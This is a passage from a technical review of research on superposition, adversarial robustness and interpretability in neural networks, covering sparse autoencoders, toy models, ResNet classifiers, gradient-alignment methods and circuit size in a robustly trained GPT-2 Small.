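The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activity, so most latents stay at zero for any one input. A variant, the TopK SAE, replaces the activity penalty by keeping only the k largest latents. Suppose a layer stores five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. A dictionary with five columns could recover all five directions, whereas principal component analysis, a standard method that looks for perpendicular axes, could return only two.

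The researcher chooses the size of an SAE's dictionary, so that size doesn't show how many features the network has. SAEs also have faults, for example that they can split one feature into several latents. Studies of real networks therefore use indirect measures, such as the SAE's reconstruction error or how activity is spread across its latents.

### Robust training in toy networks

In small artificial networks, the features are known. Gorton and Lewis used the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 equally important features compressed into 20 dimensions. They measured superposition by summing the squared weights in the model's weight matrix W and dividing by the number of dimensions. A feature's vector in W has a length of about 1 if the network represents the feature and near 0 if it drops it, so the result is roughly the number of represented features per dimension.

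They first varied superposition through the data, training 30 networks on inputs in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. They attacked each network with the same L2 budget as Elhage and colleagues, 10% of the average input length, but took one gradient step from a slightly noisy input instead of calculating the attack from the weights. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension. When they calculated the attack from the weights instead, the correlation between the two was about 0.99.

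Part of this follows from geometry. Before the ReLU, the largest change that an L2 budget ε allows in the reading of feature j is

ε · √( Σ (vᵢ · vⱼ)² )

where the sum covers all features, including j itself. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on the total overlap. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps between different features add up to at least d(d − m)/m, counting each pair twice. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the limit is 400, or 4 per feature. If the overlap is spread evenly at this limit, an attacker can shift any reading by √5 · ε, about 2.2 times as much as without overlap.

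The exception to this pattern came at intermediate sparsity, where the networks stored features as pairs of opposite directions and vulnerability dipped sharply before rising again. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip. It possibly occurs because each feature then overlaps with only one other, and an active feature gives its partner a negative false reading, which the ReLU removes. The dip suggests that vulnerability depends on how features overlap as well as on how many there are.

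Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs, which makes the networks harder to compare. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the trend rather than create it, since fewer active features leave fewer ReLUs open for an attack to pass through. Their second experiment avoids most of this problem by comparing ordinary and robust networks at the same sparsity. They trained the robust networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, the robust network was less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. In one pair that they compared in detail, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network. Attacked inputs activated many overlapping features in the ordinary network but few in the robust one. The features that remained in superposition kept a very similar arrangement.

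Gorton and Lewis offer the intuition that ordinary training reduces interference on average inputs, while adversarial training reduces the worst interference an attacker can cause. But the robust networks were often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension, so having fewer features per dimension wasn't the only improvement.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that the measure depends on the scale of the weights. Shortening every direction vector by 10% lowers it by 19%, although the network still represents the same features at the same angles. Such shrinkage could account for some of the measure's fall under robust training.

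### Which features robust training drops

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, counted dropped features directly, treating a feature as dropped if its direction was shorter than 0.01. The toy networks again had 100 features and 20 dimensions. Robust training dropped more features than ordinary training at all four sparsity levels tested, so shrinkage can't be the whole explanation.

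To find out which features robust training drops, Elimadi built a data set by multiplying 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 (the robust features) and the other 70 by 0.2 (the non-robust features). The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity level, while the ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels. Elimadi concludes that robust training reduces superposition by abandoning non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store.

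The chosen amplitudes account for much of this result. At the highest sparsity tested, each feature is active in 10% of inputs. An active non-robust feature then has a value between 0.18 and 0.20, and an active robust one between 5.4 and 6.0. A typical input has three active robust features, and the average input length is about 9.4. The attack budget is 10% of that, or about 0.94, which is nearly five times the largest value a non-robust feature can take. About seven non-robust features are active in a typical input, with a combined length of 0.5, so an attacker could erase all seven without using the whole budget.

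Dropping the non-robust features also adds very little to the loss. The loss sums squared errors, so a robust feature counts (6.0/0.2)² = 900 times as much as a non-robust one. All 70 non-robust features together make up about 0.26% of the squared size of the data. Ordinary training kept them at high sparsity, so the attacks did make a difference, but random noise of a similar size might have had the same effect. Elimadi did not test this, and notes that the networks can be sensitive to the ratio between the two amplitudes. A more demanding test would bring the amplitudes closer together until some non-robust features were worth keeping.

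The choice of sparsity levels also favours the result. Elimadi tested features that were absent 78%, 80%, 88% or 90% of the time because robust training consistently dropped more features than ordinary training in this range. When features were absent 70% of the time or less, both kinds of network dropped most of them, and at 98% or more both kept them all. The explanation therefore doesn't cover the sparsest inputs, where toy networks pack the most features into each dimension.

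These toy networks reconstruct their inputs, so there are no labels for a feature to predict, and "non-robust" means small. Elimadi acknowledges that the data set only approximates the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. The experiment shows that robust training can discard features that an attacker can easily overwhelm, but it doesn't show that this happens in an image classifier.

Elimadi also reports that the dropped features overlapped more harmfully with other features than the kept ones did. This is weak evidence, because a dropped feature's vector has almost no length, so its angle to other vectors may mean little.

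### Reconstruction error in real networks

Gorton and Lewis next studied ResNet-18 image classifiers on ImageNet, one trained without attacks and three trained against attacks with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. They trained SAEs on the outputs of the network's four main stages, with eight times as many dictionary elements as channels. The paper lists 256 to 2,048 channels per stage, which is the range for a ResNet-50. A ResNet-18 has 64 to 512, so part of the description is wrong.

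The SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, whether 8, 16 or 32 latents were active at a time. Gorton and Lewis take lower error as a sign of less superposition. If a layer represents fewer features, a dictionary of fixed size can cover more of them, fewer are active at once, and the SAE is less likely to confuse one with another. They couldn't think of any other change in the network that would lower the error.

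A language model shows a similar pattern. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued training GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, with and without attacks. The attacks changed the list of numbers that represents each word or word fragment. An attack raised the ordinary model's loss by 1.64 and the most robust model's loss by 0.36. SAE reconstruction error was 2.65% lower in the robust model, and results were nearly identical across three SAEs per model. On a task that involved choosing the right name to complete a sentence, 1,196 latents were active in the robust model, 26% fewer than the 1,612 in the ordinary one.

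Elimadi also measured the activations without an SAE. With stronger training attacks, their variation became more concentrated in a few directions. Elimadi takes this to confirm that robust models have simpler representations, but the concentration also suggests another reason for the lower SAE error. If a layer's activations varied along only eight directions, a dictionary containing those directions and their opposites could reconstruct every activation with at most eight active latents, whether or not the network's features overlapped.

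Concentration could even increase superposition, since the same number of features would have to share fewer dimensions. Weight-decay experiments by Stevinson and colleagues suggest this. So lower reconstruction error is compatible with less superposition but doesn't measure it.

### Active latents under attack

Gorton and Lewis also used their SAEs to test whether attacks exploit interference. If they do, an attacked image should activate more latents than the original, because the attacker makes absent features appear to be present. The table shows the average number of active latents over 100,000 images at the first layer and the four stages.

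| Part of the network | Clean images | After FGSM | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

At the last stage, PGD raised the number from 126 to 351, while FGSM, the weaker attack, barely changed it. Gorton and Lewis suggest that repeated steps let an attacker build up interference from layer to layer. These figures compare clean images with attacked ones, so they measure how attacks affect the latents, not how robust training does.

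The rise could also have a cause other than interference. An attack could produce activations unlike those the SAE was trained on, and the SAE might need many latents to reconstruct them. Stevinson and colleagues tested part of this explanation on a vision transformer from CLIP. They replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network. On images that the network normally classified correctly, accuracy was 99% at the first three of the four layers tested and 86% at the last. On attacked images, accuracy rose from 0% to only 1% or 2% at the first three layers and 11% at the last. The reconstructions therefore preserve most of what makes the attack work. This doesn't establish that each active latent corresponds to a feature the network uses, and the network was different from the one in the table.

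Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to change superposition in real networks, so they can't test whether reducing it would make an image classifier robust, or estimate how much of the classifier's vulnerability it causes. Their claim that superposition and robustness each affect the other is limited to toy networks.

### Counting features by entropy

Bereska and colleagues tested the same prediction with a different measure and found that robust training can also increase the number of features. They train an SAE on a layer and add up each latent's activity over many inputs. If pᵢ is latent i's share of the total activity, the effective number of features F and the superposition measure ψ are

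F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ), ψ = F / N

where N is the number of neurons. The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy, which is highest when activity is spread evenly. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one latent has 70% of the activity and three others have 10% each, F is 2.6. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons the layer would need to carry the same features without interference, so a layer is in superposition when ψ is above 1.

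To validate the measure, they trained 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into five neurons. Estimates of ψ from an SAE had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated directly from the networks' weights. In networks that sorted or reversed short sequences, where features are rarely absent and theory predicts little superposition, ψ didn't rise above 1, and compressing the networks further made them fail instead.

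The count depends on the SAE's settings. With a strong enough penalty on activity, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew, but with a weak penalty it kept rising because the SAE split features into finer and finer parts. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical settings and not treating F as a literal count.

They then trained small classifiers against PGD with increasing budgets, using either MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing pictures. Robust training as much as doubled the feature count when there were two classes, but reduced it by up to 60% when there were ten, most strongly in early layers.

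For each network, Bereska and colleagues fitted a slope, the relative change in the feature count per unit of ε. Each step up in difficulty, from two classes to three, five and ten, lowered the slope by 0.745 on average. At their largest MNIST budget, ε = 0.3, that is a difference of about 22% of the original count per step. Greater width raised the slope. Among networks with one hidden layer, those with eight units lost features at every level of difficulty, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes.

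They also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Robust training reduced the feature count by up to half in early layers. The count stayed about the same in the middle layers and rose to as much as four times its original value in the last two stages. This increase disappeared in networks a quarter as wide. The overall slope rose by 31 for each unit of the natural logarithm of width, and approached 80 in the widest networks. At a budget of 8/255, a slope of 80 means adding about 2.5 times the original count.

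The overall slope for a ResNet-18 mostly describes its late layers, because Bereska and colleagues weighted each layer by its number of parameters, and the last stage of a standard ResNet-18 holds about three quarters of the network's parameters. The relationship with width is also based on only four widths.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that robust training adds features when a network has more capacity than its task needs and removes them when it doesn't. Some of their results don't fit this rule. In three-class tasks, for instance, the number of features rose under moderate attacks and then fell below its starting value under stronger ones.

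### Whether the findings conflict

The next table sets the main results side by side.

| Study | Network and data | Measure | Effect of robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton and Lewis | Toy networks | Squared weights per dimension | Lower |
| Gorton and Lewis | ResNet-18, ImageNet | SAE error | Lower |
| Elimadi | GPT-2 Small | SAE error | 2.65% lower |
| Bereska and colleagues | Small networks, two classes | Effective features | Up to 2 times as many |
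| Bereska and colleagues | Small networks, ten classes | Effective features | Up to 60% fewer |
| Bereska and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, early layers | Effective features | Up to 50% fewer |
| Bereska and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, late layers | Effective features | Up to 4 times as many |

The two ResNet-18 studies may have reached different results because they used different datasets. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so a network of the same size has much less capacity to spare on ImageNet. Under the rule that Bereska and colleagues propose, robust training on ImageNet would then reduce the number of features, which is what Gorton and Lewis infer from the lower SAE error.

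But the two measures can also give conflicting results for the same network. Reconstruction error depends on how well a few latents describe each input, while F depends on how evenly activity is spread over latents across the whole data set. A robust network could use a greater variety of latents overall and still need only a few for each image, in which case its reconstruction error would fall while F rose.

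F doesn't measure the angles between features. In the four-latent example, changing the shares from 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% to 25% each raises F from 2.6 to 4 even if the four directions don't move. More features also don't require more overlap if the layer has room for them. Bereska and colleagues mostly report counts relative to the same network without robust training. If ψ doubled from 0.3 to 0.6, the layer would have twice as many effective features but still no superposition by their definition. This is most likely in wide networks on easy tasks, which is also where they found increases.

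Attacked inputs may inflate some of the increases, because Bereska and colleagues estimated the slopes from pooled measurements on clean and attacked images. If attacked images activate more latents, as they did in Gorton and Lewis's ImageNet network, pooling would make the feature count seem to grow more with the budget. Bereska and colleagues found that the gap between clean and attacked images varied unpredictably from negligible to substantial, so pooling probably affects some of their results more than others.

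The studies therefore don't clearly contradict each other, but they don't confirm the prediction for real networks either. Robust training reduces superposition in toy networks, where researchers can measure it. In real networks, it often makes activations easier for an SAE to reconstruct, but something other than reduced superposition could plausibly explain that. The results of Bereska and colleagues are evidence against the simple claim that networks become robust by representing fewer features. But networks could still become robust by reducing harmful overlap, because a wide network might add features and reduce overlap at the same time.

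Applying both measures to the same networks would show whether the disagreement comes from the measures or the tasks. To test whether overlap causes vulnerability, researchers would need to reduce it in a network of fixed width, without adversarial training, and then attack the network. Shi and colleagues still list it as an open question whether reducing overlap can improve robustness while preserving accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues came closest to this test in image classifiers by widening the layer before the class scores. This reduced overlap between classes but hardly changed accuracy under attack.

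If superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, Gorton and Lewis expect that making a network robust will unavoidably reduce the number of features it can store, because it loses the extra features that superposition allows. Extra width might make up for that loss, which would fit both the increases in wide networks and the earlier finding by Mądry and colleagues that small networks trained against PGD could fail to learn anything useful.

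The increases in feature count also complicate the usual explanation of why robust networks seem easier to interpret. If they were easier only because they represented fewer features, networks that gain features shouldn't be easier to interpret. Bereska and colleagues didn't measure interpretability, but they suggest that robust training may instead replace shortcuts that people can't interpret with richer features closer to human perception, or that the benefit may occur only in networks that lose features.

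## Whether robust networks are easier to interpret

People call a network interpretable for at least three reasons. Its input gradients may look like the object in the picture, its internal activations may break down into recognisable parts, or researchers may be able to work out how it computes the answer from the input. A network can have one of these properties without the others. For example, the logistic regression that tells 3s from 7s is simple enough to check by hand, but Goodfellow and colleagues didn't find its gradient recognisable.

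The joint-remedy reading holds that robustness makes networks interpretable and that interpretability makes them robust. Most of the evidence in both directions concerns gradients.

### Gradients that resemble the image

Tsipras and colleagues, who proved that making a network robust can reduce its accuracy, displayed the loss gradients of individual images as pictures after only rescaling the values and clipping the extremes. The gradients of ordinary networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks showed edges and other features that a person would consider important.

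They then ran PGD with a budget much larger than the one used in training. Attacks on an ordinary network produced noisy copies of the original image, while attacks on a robust network often produced what looked like a picture of another class. This is also evidence that the robust networks' gradients weren't masked, because following the gradient led to images that really had changed class.

Tsipras and colleagues' explanation is that a robust network has to ignore small changes to the pixels, as people do, so whatever it still responds to should be closer to what people respond to. They called these experiments exploratory, and the evidence was a set of pictures judged by eye.

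The effect also appears without training against attacks. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, changed images to raise the score of a chosen class. With an ordinary network, this usually gives a grainy version of the original. With randomized smoothing, as with adversarial training, the images came to resemble the chosen class. Averaging may explain part of this result, because the gradient of a smoothed classifier is an average over many noisy copies of the image, and such averages tend to look cleaner even when the underlying network is ordinary.

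### Why alignment equals distance in a linear classifier

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, showed that for the simplest linear classifiers, robustness and a gradient that resembles the image are the same thing. Take a classifier that answers according to the sign of w · x. Its gradient with respect to the image is w. To change the answer, a perturbation has to change the score by at least |w · x|. A perturbation of length r can change the score by at most r‖w‖, and it does so when it points along w. The distance from x to the decision boundary is therefore

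ρ(x) = |w · x| / ‖w‖

Etmann and colleagues define the alignment between an image and the gradient of a score f as

α(x) = |x · ∇f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

This is the length of the image times the absolute cosine of the angle between the image and the gradient. Because ∇f(x) equals w, the two formulas are identical.

For example, suppose the image x is (3, 4), which has length 5. If w points along (3, 4), the gradient is a scaled copy of the image and the boundary is 5 away from x. If w is (1, 0), the boundary is 3 away. If w is (4, −3), the image and the gradient are at right angles, and the boundary passes through x.

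Adding a constant b to the score breaks the equality. The distance becomes |w · x + b| / ‖w‖, while the alignment stays the same. With w = (1, 0) and b = −2.9, the point (3, 4) still has an alignment of 3 but is only 0.1 from the boundary. A well-aligned gradient therefore doesn't guarantee robustness. But the distance can't exceed α(x) + |b| / ‖w‖, so a very robust linear classifier with a small constant must have a well-aligned gradient.

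A deep network with ReLU units has a similar formula:

f(x) = x · ∇f(x) + β(x)

Here β(x) collects the effects of the constants in all the layers. If β(x) is large, the link between robustness and alignment is weak. Having multiple classes weakens it further, because a saliency map usually shows the gradient of the predicted class's score, while the distance to the boundary depends on the difference between that score and the score of the nearest competing class. The distance formula also assumes that the network stays linear all the way to the boundary. This assumption mattered little in the experiments, where distances estimated from the gradient correlated closely with those found by a strong attack.

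Etmann and colleagues trained 16 MNIST networks and a series of ImageNet networks with different penalties on the size of the input gradient. Networks with a larger median distance to the boundary also had a larger median alignment, although on MNIST the alignment levelled off. For individual images, the two measures were closely correlated on MNIST but had no visible correlation on ImageNet. The linear argument therefore describes a trend across networks but can't predict which photographs will have a clear gradient.

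Even the trend on ImageNet may have a second cause, because the penalty appears to have made those networks more linear, which strengthens the link between robustness and alignment. As the networks became more robust, alignment's share of the upper limit on distance rose from below 0.55 to almost 0.85, measured on the difference between the top two scores.

Alignment is also an imperfect measure of readability. It depends on which brightness counts as zero. When black is zero, black pixels add nothing to x · ∇f(x), even where a missing stroke makes a digit a 3 rather than an 8. And a gradient that copied the whole photograph would have the highest possible alignment without showing which parts of it mattered.

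### Robustness off the data manifold

A more general explanation involves the data manifold, the thin region that real images occupy. Some small changes to a photograph lead along the manifold to other realistic images, and the rest lead off it. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) argue in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that gradients look meaningful when a network is less sensitive to changes off the manifold than to changes along it.

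Split the gradient g into a part along the manifold, g_on, and a part at right angles to it, g_off. A small noise vector u changes the output by about g · u. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, the average squared change is σ²‖g‖². If the noise is restricted to directions off the manifold, it is σ²‖g_off‖². Dividing one by the other gives

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

This ratio measures how sensitive the network is off the manifold, and it is also the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. If g_on has length 3 and g_off has length 1, the ratio is one tenth. So for small noise, a network is robust off the manifold exactly when its gradient lies along the manifold.

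Some realistic changes don't affect the label. The background of a photograph, for example, may be unrelated to whether the animal in it is a cat or a dog. Srinivas and colleagues call such a background the distractor and the animal the signal. They prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier, which is computed from the true distribution of every class, lies entirely in the signal. They hypothesize that a model's gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they too lie entirely in the signal.

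Robust training treats all directions alike, so we need some other explanation for why it would favour the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues consider a penalty on ‖g‖², which equals ‖g_on‖² + ‖g_off‖², where g_on is the part of the gradient along the manifold and g_off is the rest. Shrinking g_on raises the ordinary loss, because telling the classes apart requires some gradient along the manifold, but shrinking g_off does not raise the loss on the training images. Tanay and Griffin picture the decision boundary as a board cutting through a sheet of paper, which represents the manifold. In that picture, the penalty pushes a leaning board upright.

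To test this, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods, each at many strengths. They estimated the manifold's directions with an autoencoder. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive off the manifold than along it. As robust training got stronger, sensitivity off the manifold fell steadily, while sensitivity along it barely changed at first. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

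Srinivas and colleagues also measured how recognisable the gradients were, instead of judging them by eye. They used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise and can estimate how to change an image's pixels to make it more probable. They compared this estimated change with each classifier's gradient, using a standard measure of perceptual similarity. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then fell. The same happened on a small-image version of ImageNet.

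Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training leads to robustness off the manifold, and that the diffusion model is only a stand-in for the ideal classifier. Their account is also in tension with the findings of Ilyas and colleagues. If photographs contain predictive patterns that people can't see, those patterns are part of the signal, and the gradient of an ideal classifier should include them. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the most accurate classifier possible isn't robust at all. Srinivas and colleagues define their ideal classifier on a slightly noisy version of the data, which might drown out the faintest patterns, but they don't test this.

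### Activations that determine what the image looks like

Robust training also changes the activations inside a network. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied the last hidden layer of ResNet-50 networks. Let R(x) be that layer's activations for image x. Starting from one photograph, x₁, they searched for a change δ that gives it the activations of an unrelated photograph, x₂:

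minimise over δ: ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖

In an ordinary network, the search succeeded while the picture still looked like x₁. Two images that look completely different to a person can therefore give the later layers nearly identical input. In a robust network, the picture came to resemble x₂, with the same main features in roughly the same form. The picture also came to resemble x₂ when the search started from random noise, and when x₂ belonged to a class the network had never seen. Ilyas and colleagues used the same procedure to build their robust training set.

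Part of this result follows from the definition of robustness. A tiny change to the pixels that moves an ordinary network's activations a long way is an adversarial attack on the hidden layer, which robust training is designed to prevent. But the effect extends far beyond the perturbations used in training. When Engstrom and colleagues limited the length of δ, they couldn't closely match the target's activations in a robust network until the limit was much larger than those perturbations.

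Engstrom and colleagues also looked at single units. Changing an image to raise one unit's activation usually gave meaningless patterns in an ordinary network. In a robust network, it gave recognisable shapes and textures that were similar whatever the starting image. The test photographs that activated the unit most strongly contained the same concept. This is better evidence of a unit's meaning than the strongest photographs alone, which were the basis of the 2013 comparison of units with random directions. However, people still judged the concepts by eye, and the researchers displayed selected units rather than measuring what share of all units had a clear meaning.

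A later study supports the claim that the activations of robust networks preserve more of what a person sees. In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) trained a simple generator to rebuild images from a network's activations. The generator reconstructed images better from a robust network than from ordinary ones.

It is possible to rebuild an image from activations without knowing which features they encode. For example, a layer that copied the pixels would allow perfect reconstruction without making the network easier to interpret. The sparse autoencoder experiments come closer to measuring whether activations break down into separate features, but their results are mixed.

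### Training a network to have readable gradients

If readable gradients cause robustness, training for them should make a network harder to attack. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020) added two terms to the ordinary loss. One rewards a small angle between the gradient of the correct class's score and a target saliency map, and the other penalises the length of that gradient.

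The best targets came from an adversarially trained network. For each image, Noack and colleagues averaged that network's gradients over 50 noisy copies, a method called SmoothGrad, and set the smaller values to zero. The table gives CIFAR-10 results from one series of their experiments, at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00% | 0.01% |
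| Penalty on gradient size only | 85.41% | 2.51% |
| SmoothGrad targets from an ordinary network | 84.39% | 1.84% |
| SmoothGrad targets from a robust network, pixels shuffled | 85.70% | 1.87% |
| Single-gradient targets from a robust network | 85.39% | 8.2% |
| SmoothGrad targets from a robust network | 85.69% | 14.25% |
| Adversarial training (the robust network itself) | 90.34% | 25.37% |

Shuffling the pixels of the targets didn't change accuracy on unaltered images but removed most of the robustness. The pattern in the targets therefore matters, and small gradients alone don't explain the improvement. In a separate test on MNIST, Noack and colleagues shuffled a growing share of the pixels, and robustness fell steadily even though the gradients became smaller.

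But targets from an ordinary network gave less than 2%, so the new network may have copied some of the robust network's behaviour. Noack and colleagues reply that SmoothGrad targets worked better than single gradients from the same robust network, and that on MNIST the new network occasionally beat the one it had learned from. These results suggest that cleaner targets help, but they don't show that readability would produce robustness without a robust network to learn from. Noack and colleagues don't recommend the method as a defence, because it requires adversarial training first.

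The attack was also weak by current standards. The reported results are averages over three runs of PGD, each with 40 steps from a random starting point. A stricter test would count an image as misclassified if any of the three runs succeeded, and would add other kinds of attack. The comparison between rows is probably more reliable than the percentages themselves.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, avoided the need for a robust network. For each training image x and every possible class t, they chose a direction g(x, t) in which the score for class t ought to rise. Their loss is

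L = cross-entropy + λ · Σ (1 − cos(∇f_t(x), g(x, t))), summed over all classes t

Here f_t is the score for class t, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The network never trains on an attacked image, and the loss doesn't directly penalise large gradients.

The simplest targets point from x towards another picture, such as the average image of class t or the most similar training image of that class. A more principled target uses a diffusion model. By Bayes' rule, the direction that makes class t more probable for a given image is

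∇ log p(t | x) = ∇ log p(x | t) − ∇ log p(x)

A diffusion model can estimate both terms on the right at a moderate noise level. Ganz and colleagues tested their networks with AutoAttack. The next table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unaltered images | L2 budget 0.5 | L∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients towards the most similar image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
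| Gradients towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

A larger λ made the gradients more recognisable and the network more robust. The method had a clearer advantage when training images were scarce. On STL-10, with 5,000 training images, diffusion targets gave 43.53% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255, compared with 28.30% for L∞ adversarial training. Against L2 attacks at twice the usual budget on CIFAR-10, they gave 30.43% accuracy, compared with 25.26% and 18.81% for the two adversarially trained networks. Adding the new term to an existing form of adversarial training raised its L∞ accuracy from 43.54% to 45.78%.

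This is the best evidence that shaping gradients can produce robustness. AutoAttack is still the minimum test, but a defence that works by changing gradients also needs testing with an attack designed against it. The figures are far below the record of 73.71%, though that record comes from a much larger network trained on far more images.

It is less clear that readable gradients themselves make a network robust. Pointing a network's gradients towards a blurry average of thousands of photographs raised its accuracy against L2 attacks from zero to 47%. Boundary tilting suggests an explanation that doesn't depend on whether people can read the gradients. A classifier is fragile when its gradient points away from the line joining the classes, and these targets turn the gradient back towards that line. The quickest way to change the network's answer is then to make the image look more like another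 class, which takes a large change.

### Training for stable explanations

An attack that changes a network's answer usually also changes its saliency map. In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved that a successful attack can't avoid changing maps whose entries add up to the score of the class they explain. One example is the class activation map, which shows how much each region of the image contributes to a class.

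Suppose an attack changes image x, with correct label y, into x′, which the network labels t. Let I(x, c) be the map for class c. Boopathy and colleagues measure the change in the maps for both classes:

D = ½ ( ‖I(x, y) − I(x′, y)‖₁ + ‖I(x, t) − I(x′, t)‖₁ )

The norm ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes. Since the entries of each map sum to a score, the total absolute change in a map is at least the change in that score. The first norm is therefore at least f_y(x) − f_y(x′), and the second is at least f_t(x′) − f_t(x). A successful attack makes f_t(x′) at least as large as f_y(x′), so adding the two gives

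D ≥ ½ ( f_y(x) − f_t(x) )

If the original scores are 8 for "monkey" and 2 for "fish", any attack that changes the answer to "fish" must change the maps by at least 3. If no attack within the budget changes the maps that much, none can cause that mistake. This limit requires the maps for both classes, because an attacker can change the map for "fish" a great deal while keeping the map for "monkey" almost unchanged.

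Boopathy and colleagues then trained networks to keep this change small. In one version, they searched within the budget for the perturbation that changed the maps most. In the other, they searched for the one that raised the classification loss most. In both, they penalised the resulting change in the maps and calculated the ordinary loss only on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the two versions classified 27% and 29% of images correctly under 200 steps of PGD, compared with 17% for their adversarially trained network. Penalising changes in the correct class's map alone gave 6.5%.

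These results are weaker than they look. The adversarially trained network scored 17%, far below the 44.04% that RobustBench lists for Mądry and colleagues' version of the method, so it was a poor example to compare against. The ordinary network still classified 6% of the images correctly at 8/255, and no fewer at 10/255, although stronger attacks reduce the accuracy of such networks to about zero. All the reported accuracies are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests samples of 200 images, the number used in the MNIST tests. A score near 30% on 200 images has a standard error of about three percentage points.

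Boopathy and colleagues checked for two signs of hidden gradients and found neither, since accuracy fell both as the budget grew and as PGD took more steps. But their training still searches for the worst perturbation of every image, as adversarial training does. The bound on D also uses only the fact that the maps add up to the scores. A map could meet that condition and mean nothing to a person, so the method rewards stable maps even if they are unreadable.

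### Recovering a computation from a robust language model

Clean gradients and easily decomposed activations would be more useful if they made a network's computation easier to recover. Elimadi tested whether they do in the same GPT-2 Small study that found lower autoencoder error after robust training. Elimadi describes it as the first controlled test of whether simpler representations lead to smaller circuits.

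Elimadi started seven models from the same published copy of GPT-2 Small and trained them on the same billion tokens (words or word fragments) in the same order. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other six were trained partly on attacked inputs, with different attack budgets and shares of attacked text. Elimadi had first tried training from scratch, but the ordinary model scored only 55.4% on the main task, and a model trained against a one-step attack failed completely under a ten-step attack.

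The main task is to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with the name that appears only once, here "Anna". All seven models chose correctly on 99.4% to 99.6% of the prompts, so a difference in their circuits can't simply reflect a difference in ability. Elimadi compared the ordinary model with the most robust of the four models that also passed a check to ensure the attack used in training wasn't too weak.

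A circuit is a part of a network that can reproduce a particular behaviour on its own. Elimadi treated GPT-2 Small as a graph of 144 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and 12 blocks that process each position separately. The graph has 32,491 connections, or edges, between these components. Elimadi used a gradient-based method to rank the edges by their estimated effect on the task.

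To test a circuit of k edges, Elimadi ran the model on a prompt and on a corrupted version with the names swapped. The chosen edges kept their values from the original prompt, and all other edges received their values from the corrupted one. If Y is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one, the circuit's faithfulness is

F(k) = ( Y(circuit) − Y(corrupted) ) / ( Y(original) − Y(corrupted) )

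If Y is 3 on the original prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, a circuit that gives 2.4 has a faithfulness of 5.4/6, or 90%. The next table shows how many edges each model needed to first reach each of five faithfulness levels.

| Faithfulness | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

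The robust model's activations were simpler by both autoencoder measures, with 2.65% lower reconstruction error and 26% fewer latents active on the task. But its circuit was larger at 70% faithfulness, the same size at 85%, four times smaller at 90% and eight times smaller at 95%. Elimadi counts a set of edges as a circuit only if its faithfulness is at least 85%, because a less faithful set doesn't reproduce the behaviour well enough.

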